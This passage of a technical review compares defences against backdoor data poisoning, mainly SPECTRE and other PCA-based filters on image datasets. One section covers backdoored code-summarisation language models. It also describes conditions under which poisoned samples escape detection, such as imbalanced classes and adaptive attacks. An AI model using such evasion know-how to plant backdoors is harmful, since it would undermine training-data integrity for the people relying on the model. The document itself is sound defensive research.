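This is the approach of SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues. It starts like the spectral signatures filter, with a network trained on the suspect data and a learned representation of each image. It then works on the class it takes to be the target:

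1. Centre the representations and project them onto their first k principal components.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with a robust estimator.
3. Whiten all the samples with these estimates, h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Give each sample a quantum entropy score, which measures how far out it lies in the directions that still have unusual variance.
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones.
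6. Retrain the network on the remaining data.

Whitening can move a poison direction with little clean variance to the top of the principal components, as in the earlier two-axis example, but it requires the clean covariance. Step 2 estimates that covariance from the mixture of clean and poisoned samples, using a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues that discards suspicious samples until the rest look Gaussian.

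The estimator first pairs up samples and subtracts one from the other, which cancels the mean. It then computes the covariance of these differences and searches for a quadratic function of the data, such as the squared projection on some direction, that varies much more than it would for a Gaussian with the same covariance. If it finds one, it discards the samples with the most extreme values and starts again. Once no such function remains, it returns the current covariance. A similar loop estimates the mean.

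An invented example shows what the search can detect. Along some direction, 95% of the values are clean and have a variance of 1 around zero, while the other 5% are poisoned and lie around +6 or −6 with the same spread. The overall variance is 2.8. If the values were Gaussian with that variance, their squares would have a variance of about 16, but the actual figure is about 71. Rescaling the axis would change both figures by the same factor, so the poison would stand out just as clearly in a direction with very little variance. Ordinary PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so it cannot use this difference in shape.

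### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, clean samples should have a variance close to 1 in every direction, and larger variances suggest poison. Let Σ̃ = (1/n) Σᵢ h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ be the covariance of all the whitened samples, and let ‖Σ̃‖₂ be its largest eigenvalue. Hayase and colleagues adapt a score that Dong, Hopkins and Li had developed for robust estimation of means:

Q_α = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1) )

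τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q_α h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q_α)

Here exp is the matrix exponential, so Q_α has the same eigenvectors as Σ̃. The score is a weighted average of the squared projections onto those eigenvectors. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)) before normalisation. The name comes from the quantum entropy term in the optimisation problem that this weighting solves.

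The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours the leading directions:

- At α = 0, every direction has the same weight, and the score is the squared length of the whitened sample divided by k.
- At α = 4, the leading direction has a weight of e⁴ ≈ 55, compared with 1 for a direction of variance 1. With 50 dimensions and only one unusual direction, the leading direction has about 53% of the total weight.
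- As α goes to infinity, only the leading direction counts. The score becomes the squared projection on the leading component, as in spectral signatures but on whitened data.

Hayase and colleagues tested five values on attacks that use one or more altered pixels as triggers. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
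|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The single leading component did badly against the largest attack, even after whitening. The 500 poisoned images varied widely in many directions, which turned the component 35.7 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. The lemma of Tran and colleagues excludes such cases by limiting the variance of both the poisoned and the clean data. Squared length worked well here because the poisoned samples were far out in many directions. In the smallest attack, they stood out in only one direction, and ordinary variation in the others hid this signal in the squared length.

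Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 in all their other experiments. A defender couldn't produce this table, because counting the remaining poison requires poison labels. But the results for α between 2 and 8 are similar, so the exact choice probably matters little.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main experiments, Hayase and colleagues labelled altered pictures of trucks as deer and trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They compared SPECTRE with the plain PCA filter, removing the same number of images from the target class with each. With 250 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 89% without a defence. Plain PCA removed 103 of the poisoned images and left the rate at 88%. SPECTRE removed 249, and the rate fell to 0.1%.

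Some of the other attacks used two or three pixels, changing one in each poisoned image and all of them at test time. The periodic attacks added a faint striped pattern to the whole image.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, undefended | Removed by PCA | Attack success after PCA | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
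| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Stripes | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 96.8% | 249 | 0.1% |
| Stripes in two directions | 250 | 98.2% | 10 | 98.6% | 248 | 0.0% |

Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. SPECTRE missed every poisoned image in the attacks that used only 15, but those attacks had hardly installed a backdoor, with success rates of at most 0.4%.

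Hayase and colleagues point out that plain PCA made matters worse for the one-pixel attack with 125 images. It removed only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83%. But they trained each model only once, so the rise may be due to chance. In the three-pixel attack with 125 images, PCA also removed no poison, yet the success rate fell from 62% to 35%. We can learn little about the filter from differences of this size between two training runs, but they are much too small to explain SPECTRE's results.

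The clean-label attacks used three versions of the method of Turner and colleagues. Two change the pixels slightly, limiting either the overall size of the change (ℓ₂) or the change to any one pixel value (ℓ∞). The third uses a generative adversarial network (GAN).

| Clean-label version | Poisoned images | Attack success, undefended | Removed by PCA | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 250 |
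| ℓ₂ | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 125 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 250 |
| ℓ∞ | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 125 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 250 |
| GAN | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 125 |

In both versions of the attack that change pixels, PCA found every poisoned image when there were 250, but at most one when there were 125. The mixture formula can explain this abrupt change. Halving a small poison share roughly halves the variance from the mean shift, and natural variation may then determine the leading component. The attack's success rate falls far more slowly than PCA's detection rate. With 62 poisoned images, the ℓ₂ version still succeeded 86% of the time. Plain PCA removed none of these images, while SPECTRE removed all of them.

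Hayase and colleagues did not retrain the models in the clean-label experiments. But where SPECTRE removed every poisoned image, a new model could not have learned the backdoor.

They also compared SPECTRE with activation clustering, which removed only 54 of the 250 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack. This comparison is less reliable because, to make the methods remove equal numbers of images, they drew images at random from whichever cluster had the larger share of poison. If that cluster contained all the poison and many clean images, a random draw would miss much of the poison, whereas the original method could remove the whole cluster. They also reduced the dimensions with PCA, which Chen and colleagues had found less effective than independent component analysis. However, they chose the cluster using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a real defender would lack.

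### Which steps matter

Hayase and colleagues tested the contribution of each step by running one version without whitening and another that whitened the data with the ordinary covariance of the clean and poisoned samples combined. Both versions still chose k automatically and used the quantum entropy score.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
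|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Stripes | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Stripes in two directions | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Stripes in two directions | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label, ℓ₂ | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label, GAN | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

The robust estimate was most important for the small dirty-label attacks. For the clean-label attacks in the table, ordinary whitening did almost as well.

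Ordinary whitening worked even though it leaves no leading component. With no meaningful direction to emphasise, the score should behave roughly like squared length, which can still reveal a compact group of poisoned samples. In the earlier two-axis example, a sample at the poison's mean had a squared distance of 32.5 after whitening with the clean covariance. Whitening with the mixture's covariance reduces this to about 12, which is still conspicuous in two dimensions, where the average squared length is 2. In 50 dimensions, the squared lengths of clean Gaussian samples average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so an extra 12 is easy to miss.

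### Choosing the number of components

The projection in step 1 has to keep enough components to include the poison's direction, but each additional component makes the covariance harder to estimate. Later components may also have heavy tails, which the robust estimator can misclassify as contamination.

Two attacks show the conflict. For a clean-label GAN attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE needed k to be 55 or less, and at k = 60 it could fail completely. For a two-pixel attack with 31 images, it needed at least 85 components. The second case has little practical importance, because those 31 images produced a success rate of only 0.2%. Across a range of attacks, however, fixed values performed unevenly:

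| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Lowest share removed in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The automatic method makes a trial run of SPECTRE for each candidate k. It computes the covariance of the samples that the trial run keeps, uses it to whiten all the samples, including the removed ones, and takes the average quantum entropy score. It then selects the k with the highest average.

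If a trial run removes the poison, the covariance of the remaining samples describes clean data, and whitening with it makes the removed samples stand out and raises the average score. If the run keeps the poison, the covariance already includes its effect, and whitening largely hides it. If the run removed nothing, every variance and the average score would be exactly 1. Removing the extremes of a clean class also raises the average somewhat, so the method relies on the poison raising it more. In the attack with 31 images, the averages for different values of k ranged only from about 1.2 to 1.6.

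### Guessing the target class

The same average score can identify the target class. The defender runs the whole search on every class and picks the combination of class and k with the highest score. Hayase and colleagues report that this identified the right class for every attack whose success rate was above 33%.

A correct guess saves a large amount of clean data, because SPECTRE then removes images from one class instead of all ten.

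If the search selects the wrong class, all the poison stays in the dataset. The search also selects only one class, so it would miss part of an attack with several target classes. And it always selects a class, even if the dataset is clean. The untargeted classes had clearly lower scores in the two attacks that Hayase and colleagues plotted, which suggests that a threshold might be possible. They did not propose one or report how the method behaves on a clean dataset.

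### What the method assumes

SPECTRE needs the poison share of the target class as an input, and uses it in the robust estimator, to choose k and to set the number of images removed. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true value in their experiments. When they varied the number of images removed in three attacks, the share of poison caught changed little once they had removed as many images as were poisoned. A defender can therefore remove somewhat too many or too few without losing much. This test does not show what happens when the robust estimator is given the wrong poison share.

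The estimator's guarantee also requires the clean samples to be Gaussian. In the invented example above, a natural subgroup, such as deer photographed in snow, could produce the same excess in the squared values as a cluster of poisoned images. The estimator might discard the subgroup, and whitening would then exaggerate its distance from the other deer. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the same ambiguity between backdoors and natural features, and a more accurate covariance estimate cannot remove it.

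Finally, the theorem that Hayase and colleagues cite for the estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions and ε the share of contaminated samples. With that many samples, the relative error in the covariance is on the order of ε log(1/ε) with a probability of at least 90%. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, d²/ε² is nearly 7 billion, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images. Projecting to 20 dimensions reduces the figure to 160,000, which is still far too many, and 100 dimensions would require about 4 million. The theorem is therefore a good reason to choose the estimator, but the evidence that it works on these data comes from the experiments.

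Hayase and colleagues tried two refinements that should help in theory, but neither improved the results. One used robust PCA for the initial projection, and the other split the samples in two and projected each half onto components fitted to the remaining half.

### Results on other pairs of classes

Hayase and colleagues conclude from their main experiments that SPECTRE succeeded in every regime they tested. The results in their appendix, which covers nine further pairs of classes, are less favourable. With a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images and at least 118 of 125 for every pair. But with a three-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, it removed at most 47 in five of the nine pairs.

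Some of these failures left a working backdoor. In a three-pixel attack on dogs and cats, 125 poisoned images produced a success rate of 53%. SPECTRE removed one of them, and the success rate after retraining was 67%. In another attack, on planes and trucks, it removed 374 of 500 poisoned images, but the success rate was still 58%, down from 99.5%.

Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. Jebreel and colleagues later measured such merging in other networks. If Hayase and colleagues are right, no covariance estimate can recover the difference at that layer, because the network has already removed it, but SPECTRE might succeed at an earlier layer.

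### Why plain PCA did better for Tran and colleagues

These results conflict with those of Tran and colleagues, whose plain PCA filter missed at most one of 250 poisoned images in 12 of 18 attacks. Hayase and colleagues also used 250 poisoned images, but plain PCA missed 147 of them in their one-pixel attack.

Differences in the setup do not obviously explain this. Hayase and colleagues matched their network to the one Tran and colleagues used, took the truck and deer classes and a trigger pixel from that earlier work, trained with the same kinds of random flips and shifts, and removed the same multiple of the assumed number of poisoned images. Yet in the earlier work, the attack on deer had a success rate of 99.3%, and the filter removed all 250 poisoned images.

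A weaker backdoor may account for part of the gap. The newer attack succeeded only 89% of the time, and Tran and colleagues had also caught less poison when the model had not fully learned their triggers. But the most they missed was 57 images. In the newer study, plain PCA also missed poison when the backdoor was strong. A one-pixel attack on frogs and birds with 500 poisoned images succeeded 99% of the time, and PCA missed 238 of those images.

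The choice of classes makes a large difference. Across the nine further pairs, plain PCA removed between 195 and 491 of 500 one-pixel images, and fewer than 400 for four of the pairs. With 125 images, it removed 94 for one pair and at most 15 for each of the others. Hayase and colleagues did not run these pairs with 250 images, so there is no direct comparison at the 5% share. Their results with 500 images are still much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who tested eight pairs.

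The type of trigger explains some of the other failures. Tran and colleagues used one small, fixed pattern in each attack, such as a single pixel. They did not test stripes or split the poison among several triggers, and plain PCA did particularly badly against both. The difference in triggers cannot explain the disagreement over single pixels.

A more likely explanation is that many of these attacks are close to the point where the leading component changes direction. The statistics Tran and colleagues published for two of their attacks support this. By the earlier calculation, 500 poisoned planes labelled as birds added a variance of about 384, compared with a largest clean variance of 285. If the mean shift stayed the same, 250 planes would add only about 210, and the leading component would follow the poison only if the clean birds already varied enough in that direction. The 57 images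 that Tran and colleagues missed were in an attack on birds. For cars labelled as cats, the same calculation gives an added variance of 296 against a clean variance of 207. Tran and colleagues missed 24 images in one attack on cats and none in another.

Near such a point, a small difference in the trained network could turn a nearly perfect result into a failure. Repeating the same attack with several random initialisations would test this directly, but Hayase and colleagues trained each poisoned model only once.

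## Comparisons across attack types, poison shares and kinds of data

Researchers have since tested the PCA-based filters against many more attacks, usually as baselines in papers that propose a competing method. They have more reason to tune their own method than the baselines, but some repeated their experiments, which Hayase and colleagues had not done. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) ran each attack three times. The results varied widely, as one would expect near the point where the leading component changes direction.

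One attack blended a second picture into 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Activation clustering caught 65.6% of the poison on average, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Those figures fit two runs that caught about 98% and one that caught nothing. The attack success rates after retraining fit the same pattern, with two models at about 2% and one at about 90%. Spectral signatures varied less on that attack, but in a clean-label attack of the same size it caught 58.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 33.8 points. A single run of either filter is therefore weak evidence of how well it works at this poison share.

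### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested both filters against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes. Their own detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, because a trigger tends to keep the prediction stable. They do not state the poison share for this comparison, but they report that every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table gives true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) in percent.

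| Attack | Change to the image | Spectral signatures, TPR / FPR | Activation clustering, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Chessboard pattern | 93.1 / 5.6 | 97.8 / 2.8 |
| Blend | Second picture blended in | 91.8 / 4.9 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| Trojan | Patch | 60.2 / 10.7 | 73.6 / 16.0 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 59.6 / 8.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 |
| ISSBA | Faint pattern, different for each image | 45.5 / 4.2 | 51.2 / 7.0 |
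| SIG | Stripes (clean-label) | 61.0 / 20.1 | 78.9 / 10.4 |
| Sleeper Agent | Hidden trigger (clean-label) | 61.3 / 5.1 | 45.6 / 17.9 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern (clean-label) | 12.1 / 8.5 | 9.3 / 26.7 |
| Adap-Patch | Patches | 85.9 / 6.7 | 91.7 / 6.6 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture | 83.6 / 8.2 | 88.0 / 9.3 |

BadNets and Blend make the same change to every poisoned image. This gives the network one signal to amplify, which should produce a large mean shift. WaNet and ISSBA change the pixels differently in each image. If the network only partly converts those changes into a common signal, the poisoned samples scatter in many directions and their mean moves less.

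In a clean-label attack, the shift comes from the alteration alone. The worst results were on Narcissus, where activation clustering flagged 27% of the clean images but only 9% of the poisoned ones, so a random selection of the same size would have caught more poison. K-means had probably split the images along a natural variation larger than the shift. Lin and colleagues report neither the shift nor the clean variance, so these explanations are inferences.

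### The poison share of the target class

Qi and colleagues do state their poison shares, which account for much of the difference between attacks. The table below shows their average true positive rates on CIFAR-10. The class shares are estimates based on the number of poisoned images.

| Attack | Share of the whole set | Share of the target class | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
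|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 3% | 91.8% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Trojan | 0.3% | 3% | 18.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs for each image) | 0.3% | 3% | 68.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 0.3% | 3% | 58.7% | 0% | 100% |
| SIG | 2% | 20% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| ISSBA | 2% | 17% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
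| WaNet | 5% | 34% | 87.2% | 94.8% | 88.7% |

ISSBA and WaNet were easy to detect here, so a trigger that varies between images does not prevent detection when there is enough poison. At a 0.3% poison share, activation clustering found nothing in three of the five attacks. In the earlier calculation for a Gaussian class, k-means needs a shift of about 8 standard deviations to find poison that makes up 3% of the class, even after rescaling, and about 3 standard deviations when poison makes up a third of the class.

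Spectral signatures had high detection rates at the larger poison shares, but also false positive rates of 29% to 48%, because the filter flags more images in each class as the poison share grows. Activation clustering flagged less than 4% of the clean images in the same three attacks.

Spectral signatures caught only 18% of the poison in the Trojan attack, although the attack success rate was 99.9%, so the network had learned the trigger thoroughly. The poison share does not fully explain this result, because SPECTRE, which whitens the data first, caught all of the poison at the same share. The mean shift was probably large enough to detect but lay in a low-variance direction.

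The number of classes also matters, because it determines how concentrated the poison is. Qi and colleagues ran the Dynamic attack at 0.3% on both CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. At that rate, poison makes up about 3% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but about 11% of an average class of signs. Activation clustering caught none of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 87% on the signs, while spectral signatures caught 68% and 92%. The images also differ between the two datasets, but detection was higher where the poison was more concentrated, as the mixture formula predicts.

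Too much poison in one class causes the opposite problem. A 5% WaNet attack on the traffic signs adds about 1,960 poisoned images to one class, while an average class has only about 900 clean ones. Activation clustering caught none of the poison. Spectral signatures caught 54% of it but also flagged 50% of the clean images, which is close to chance.

*SCR* tested SPECTRE on Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, and gave it both the target class and the true number of poisoned images. A 1% BadNets attack put 1,000 poisoned images into one class. SPECTRE caught 50.8% of them with a false positive rate of 0.50%, which amounts to about 495 images, or nearly every clean image in the class. The clean images looked like outliers because they were the minority in that class.

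A high true positive rate can be just as misleading. On CIFAR-100, which also has 500 training images per class, a 5% BadNets attack added 2,500 poisoned images to the target class. SPECTRE caught 82.8% of them, but it flagged about 2,500 of the 3,000 images in the class, and choosing that many at random would have caught 83%.

### Unequal class sizes

Lin and colleagues also reduced nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and left the target class at full size. They drew the poisoned images from the small classes. Detection of the BadNets attack fell quickly as the imbalance grew:

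| Largest class relative to the others | Spectral signatures, TPR | Activation clustering, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.1% | 97.8% |
| 2 times | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| 10 times | 35.2% | 50.8% |
| 100 times | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0.0% |

They attribute the decline to the majority class dominating the statistics. A more specific explanation is that poison makes up a smaller share of the target class as that class grows. In the balanced set, poisoning 0.3% of all images poisons about 3% of the target class. That share falls to about 1.6% at a ratio of 2, and to about 0.3% at a ratio of 200, where the target class holds 96% of the data. If the mean shift stays the same, the variance it adds is roughly ten times smaller at a ratio of 200 than in the balanced set.

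The attack does not weaken correspondingly. In a separate test on imbalanced MNIST digits, 18 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 95%. Fraud records and medical scans often have one very common class, so an attacker who targets that class could evade these filters without a special trigger.

### Attacks designed to reduce separation

Attackers can also design poisoned samples so that a trained network separates them less clearly from clean ones. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are two such attacks, and the published results on them conflict.

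| Attack and filter | TPR, Lin and colleagues | TPR, Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch, spectral signatures | 85.9% | 1.1% |
| Adap-Patch, activation clustering | 91.7% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend, spectral signatures | 83.6% | 51.6% |
| Adap-Blend, activation clustering | 88.0% | 0% |

Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training set. Lin and colleagues don't report their poison share, so a direct comparison is impossible, but their false positive rates for spectral signatures give a rough indication of it. The rates imply poison shares of about 0.5% and 0.6% if they removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from every class, or about 9% and 11% if they removed that number from the target class alone.

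Poison shares near 10% would easily explain the disagreement. Shares near 0.5% could explain it only if both attacks were close to the detection threshold. Adap-Blend, at least, seems to have been close, since Qi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 30 points for spectral signatures on that attack.

The training set-ups differed too. Lin and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data with Adam, while Qi and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 for 200 passes with stochastic gradient descent. The choice of network can matter, since Qi and colleagues found that Adap-Blend poison stood out much more in the standard ResNet-18 than in a far smaller ResNet-20.

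Another reason for caution about the higher figures is that, in the ten-attack comparison, spectral signatures caught more of the poison from these two attacks than from the ordinary Trojan attack. The two attacks may not have reduced the separation in that set-up. If so, the results do not show that the filters can withstand attacks that do reduce it.

### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Poor baseline results can also come from poor settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, investigated this without proposing a rival filter. They used models that write short summaries of Python functions. The attacker adds a trigger to some functions and replaces their summaries with one fixed, false sentence.

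The experiments tested three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of code, which has no effect on the program. A grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules, and an adaptive trigger depends on the function around it. The poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

The researchers varied three settings of the filter:

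- **Number of components.** They scored samples on the top 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50 components.
- **Source of the representations.** They used either CodeBERT or CodeT5, two models trained on code.
- **Amount removed.** They removed either 10% or 15% of the data.

Testing each of the 28 combinations on each of the nine attacks took 252 experiments and 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors. The table compares the best combination for each attack with the default from earlier work on code, which uses ten components and removes 1.5 times the poison share.

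| Trigger | Poison share | Attack success, default | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The default was poor for several of the larger attacks. Le and colleagues state that it was suboptimal in six of the nine cases and that better settings lowered the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 points. Their results show a reduction in only five cases, and the average includes a sixth with none. In one of the five, the rate fell only from 100% to 99%, which makes no practical difference. Tuning helped substantially in the other four, but in two of those the backdoor still worked more than a quarter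 of the time.

A defender could not choose the best setting this way, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. Le and colleagues looked for an easier measure and found that the fraction of the remaining data that is clean predicted attack success much better than the true positive rate did, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31. This makes sense because a backdoor depends on how much poison remains. Catching 90% of the poison leaves about 0.1% of the data poisoned in a 1% attack, but about 1% in a 10% attack. Both measures require poison labels, so researchers can use them to compare settings, but a defender without labels cannot use them to choose one.

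The number of components mattered most at the 1% poison share. The average attack success rate after filtering was 10.8% with ten or more components and 97.8% with three or fewer, probably because the direction of so little poison appears among the later components. At 5% and 10%, fewer components gave slightly better averages, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

The researchers then tried 50 components instead of 10 on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, with 1% poison. Attack success fell from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one, but stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. All these rates are multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few test examples.

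### False alarms on clean data

Most of these comparisons use only poisoned datasets. Qi and colleagues also ran the filters on unpoisoned data and retrained a network on what remained.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 images flagged | Accuracy after retraining | Traffic signs flagged | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.1% | – | 97.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 15.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% | 94.8% |
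| Activation clustering | 3.5% | 91.6% | 7.1% | 95.3% |
| SPECTRE | 7.5% | 92.0% | 3.1% | 95.9% |

The rates for spectral signatures reflect the quota, not the images. On CIFAR-10, the 15% rate equals the quota for an assumed limit of 500 poisoned images. The traffic signs have many more classes, and a similar quota removes a larger share of each small class. The only other limit in these experiments was that the filter could remove at most half of a class. SPECTRE flagged half as many CIFAR-10 images because it examined only the half of the classes with the highest scores.

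Activation clustering removed less than a quarter as many CIFAR-10 images as spectral signatures, but accuracy fell almost as much. This may be because, in these tests, it removed any cluster that contained less than 35% of its class. The 3.5% of images it removed is 1,750 images, or about a third of one class, so it may typically have discarded one large natural subgroup. Losing most pictures of a particular kind of dog would probably reduce accuracy more than losing the same number of images spread across all classes. Qi and colleagues don't report which images the filter removed or the accuracy for each class, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

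### Training the poison apart

Qi and colleagues argue that these filters wait passively for an ordinary training run to separate the poison. Their alternative, confusion training, changes the training so that the network forgets how to classify clean images but keeps the backdoor. It works as follows:

1. Train a network normally on the suspect data.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect data and trusted clean images with random wrong labels, which receive 19 times as much weight.
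3. Change the wrong labels at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.
4. Keep the samples with the lowest training error and repeat the process on this smaller set, for six rounds in total.
5. Flag the samples that the final network still assigns to their given labels.

The wrong labels break the usual connection between an image's content and its class. The trusted images contain no trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the connection between the trigger and the target class. PCA still has a small role in finding the likely target class. The method projects each class onto two leading components and checks whether two Gaussian distributions fit much better than one.

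Confusion training caught at least 96% of the poison in all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of at most 3.5%. On the traffic signs, it caught at least 94%. It caught more than 99% of the poison in both a set of 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and a table of 600,000 software files. When the data contained no poison, it flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of the traffic signs.

The method took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for spectral signatures, and used 2,000 clean images. These images can be unlabeled, because the backdoored network can label them. With only 250 clean images, the true positive rate fell as low as 84% and the false positive rate rose as high as 21%. Detection often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 networks.

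Other researchers got worse results from this method. Lin and colleagues found that it caught 22% of Narcissus poison, while ASSET, another method that trains a network to separate the two groups, caught 92%. In *SCR*'s experiments, it caught none of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 at a poison share of 1%, although Qi and colleagues had reported catching 96% at a share of only 0.3%. The number of clean images probably doesn't explain the gap, because the later test used 300 and the original method had still caught 93% with 250. Such a large gap for the same method and attack suggests that a baseline's result can depend heavily on implementation details, and the same may be true of the figures for the PCA-based filters.

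### Subtracting what clean samples can explain

*SCR* proposes a more direct way to remove natural variation. The defender supplies 30 trusted, correctly labelled images for each class. For each suspect sample with representation h, the method finds the weighted average of the trusted representations in the same class that comes closest to h, then subtracts it:

r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

The weights αⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1. The result r contains whatever the clean samples could not reproduce. Unlike the PCA residual, it does not depend on components fitted to the suspect data.

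The method then fits two Gaussian distributions to the values of r in each class. One represents clean samples and has its centre fixed at zero, while the centre of the other can move. A sample's score is its projection on the direction of the movable centre. Because the trusted images define zero, the method does not rely on the poison being a minority. In the Tiny ImageNet attack where SPECTRE flagged nearly every clean image in the target class, this method caught all the poison with a false positive rate of 0.06%.

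Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the method caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples on average and flagged 2.0% of the clean ones. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it caught 99.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned samples on average and flagged less than 0.5% of the clean ones.

The method also flagged nothing in the three unpoisoned datasets, but only because it compares the size of the shift across classes and examines just the classes that stand out strongly. It needs this comparison because it fits the direction to the same samples it then scores, so even a clean class appears to contain a shifted group. Without the comparison, it flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean samples, although the researchers had set the threshold to flag about 1%. The comparison assumes that the attacker has chosen a single target class, and it does not solve the general problem of telling a backdoor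 from a natural feature.

Removing the flagged samples and retraining lowered the average attack success rate to below 1% on each dataset. The false positives reduced accuracy on the target class by 2 to 4 points compared with removing only the poison.

The method assumes the defender has some clean data. It uses 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 but 3,000 for CIFAR-100, or 6% of its training set. Detection got worse with very small reference sets. Someone also has to ensure that the images are clean. Lin and colleagues, whose detector needs 100 trusted images, explicitly exclude attackers who can poison the trusted set.

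## Experiments on data with no class labels, including web-scale collections

Almost every PCA-based filter uses class labels to group the data, but a defender who has no trusted clean images may have no labels either. Text and photographs gathered from the web usually come without them.

Even FL-PBM, which Wehbi and colleagues recommend for data with unreliable labels, runs PCA on one class at a time. Grouping by class helps the defender in a dirty-label attack because it puts the poisoned examples together in the target class. Without labels, the defender has to search the whole collection at once.

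### What pooling does to the signal

If one CIFAR-10 class contains 250 poisoned images, they make up 4.8% of the class but only 0.5% of the training set. A mean shift of Δ between clean and poisoned images adds variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², where ε is the poisoned fraction. This is 0.0454‖Δ‖² in the class and 0.0050‖Δ‖² in the pooled data. The signal is about nine times weaker in the pooled data, so the shift would have to be three times as large to add the same variance.

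The background also grows. Within one class, the poison competes with the variation among birds, say. In the pooled data it also competes with the differences between birds, ships and trucks. Suppose that the ten classes are equally large and that their means all lie a distance D apart. The differences between the means then produce a variance of D²/20 in each of nine directions. If the poison lies in some other direction, and the variation within classes is the same in every direction, the leading component points at the poison only when

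0.0050‖Δ‖² > D²/20

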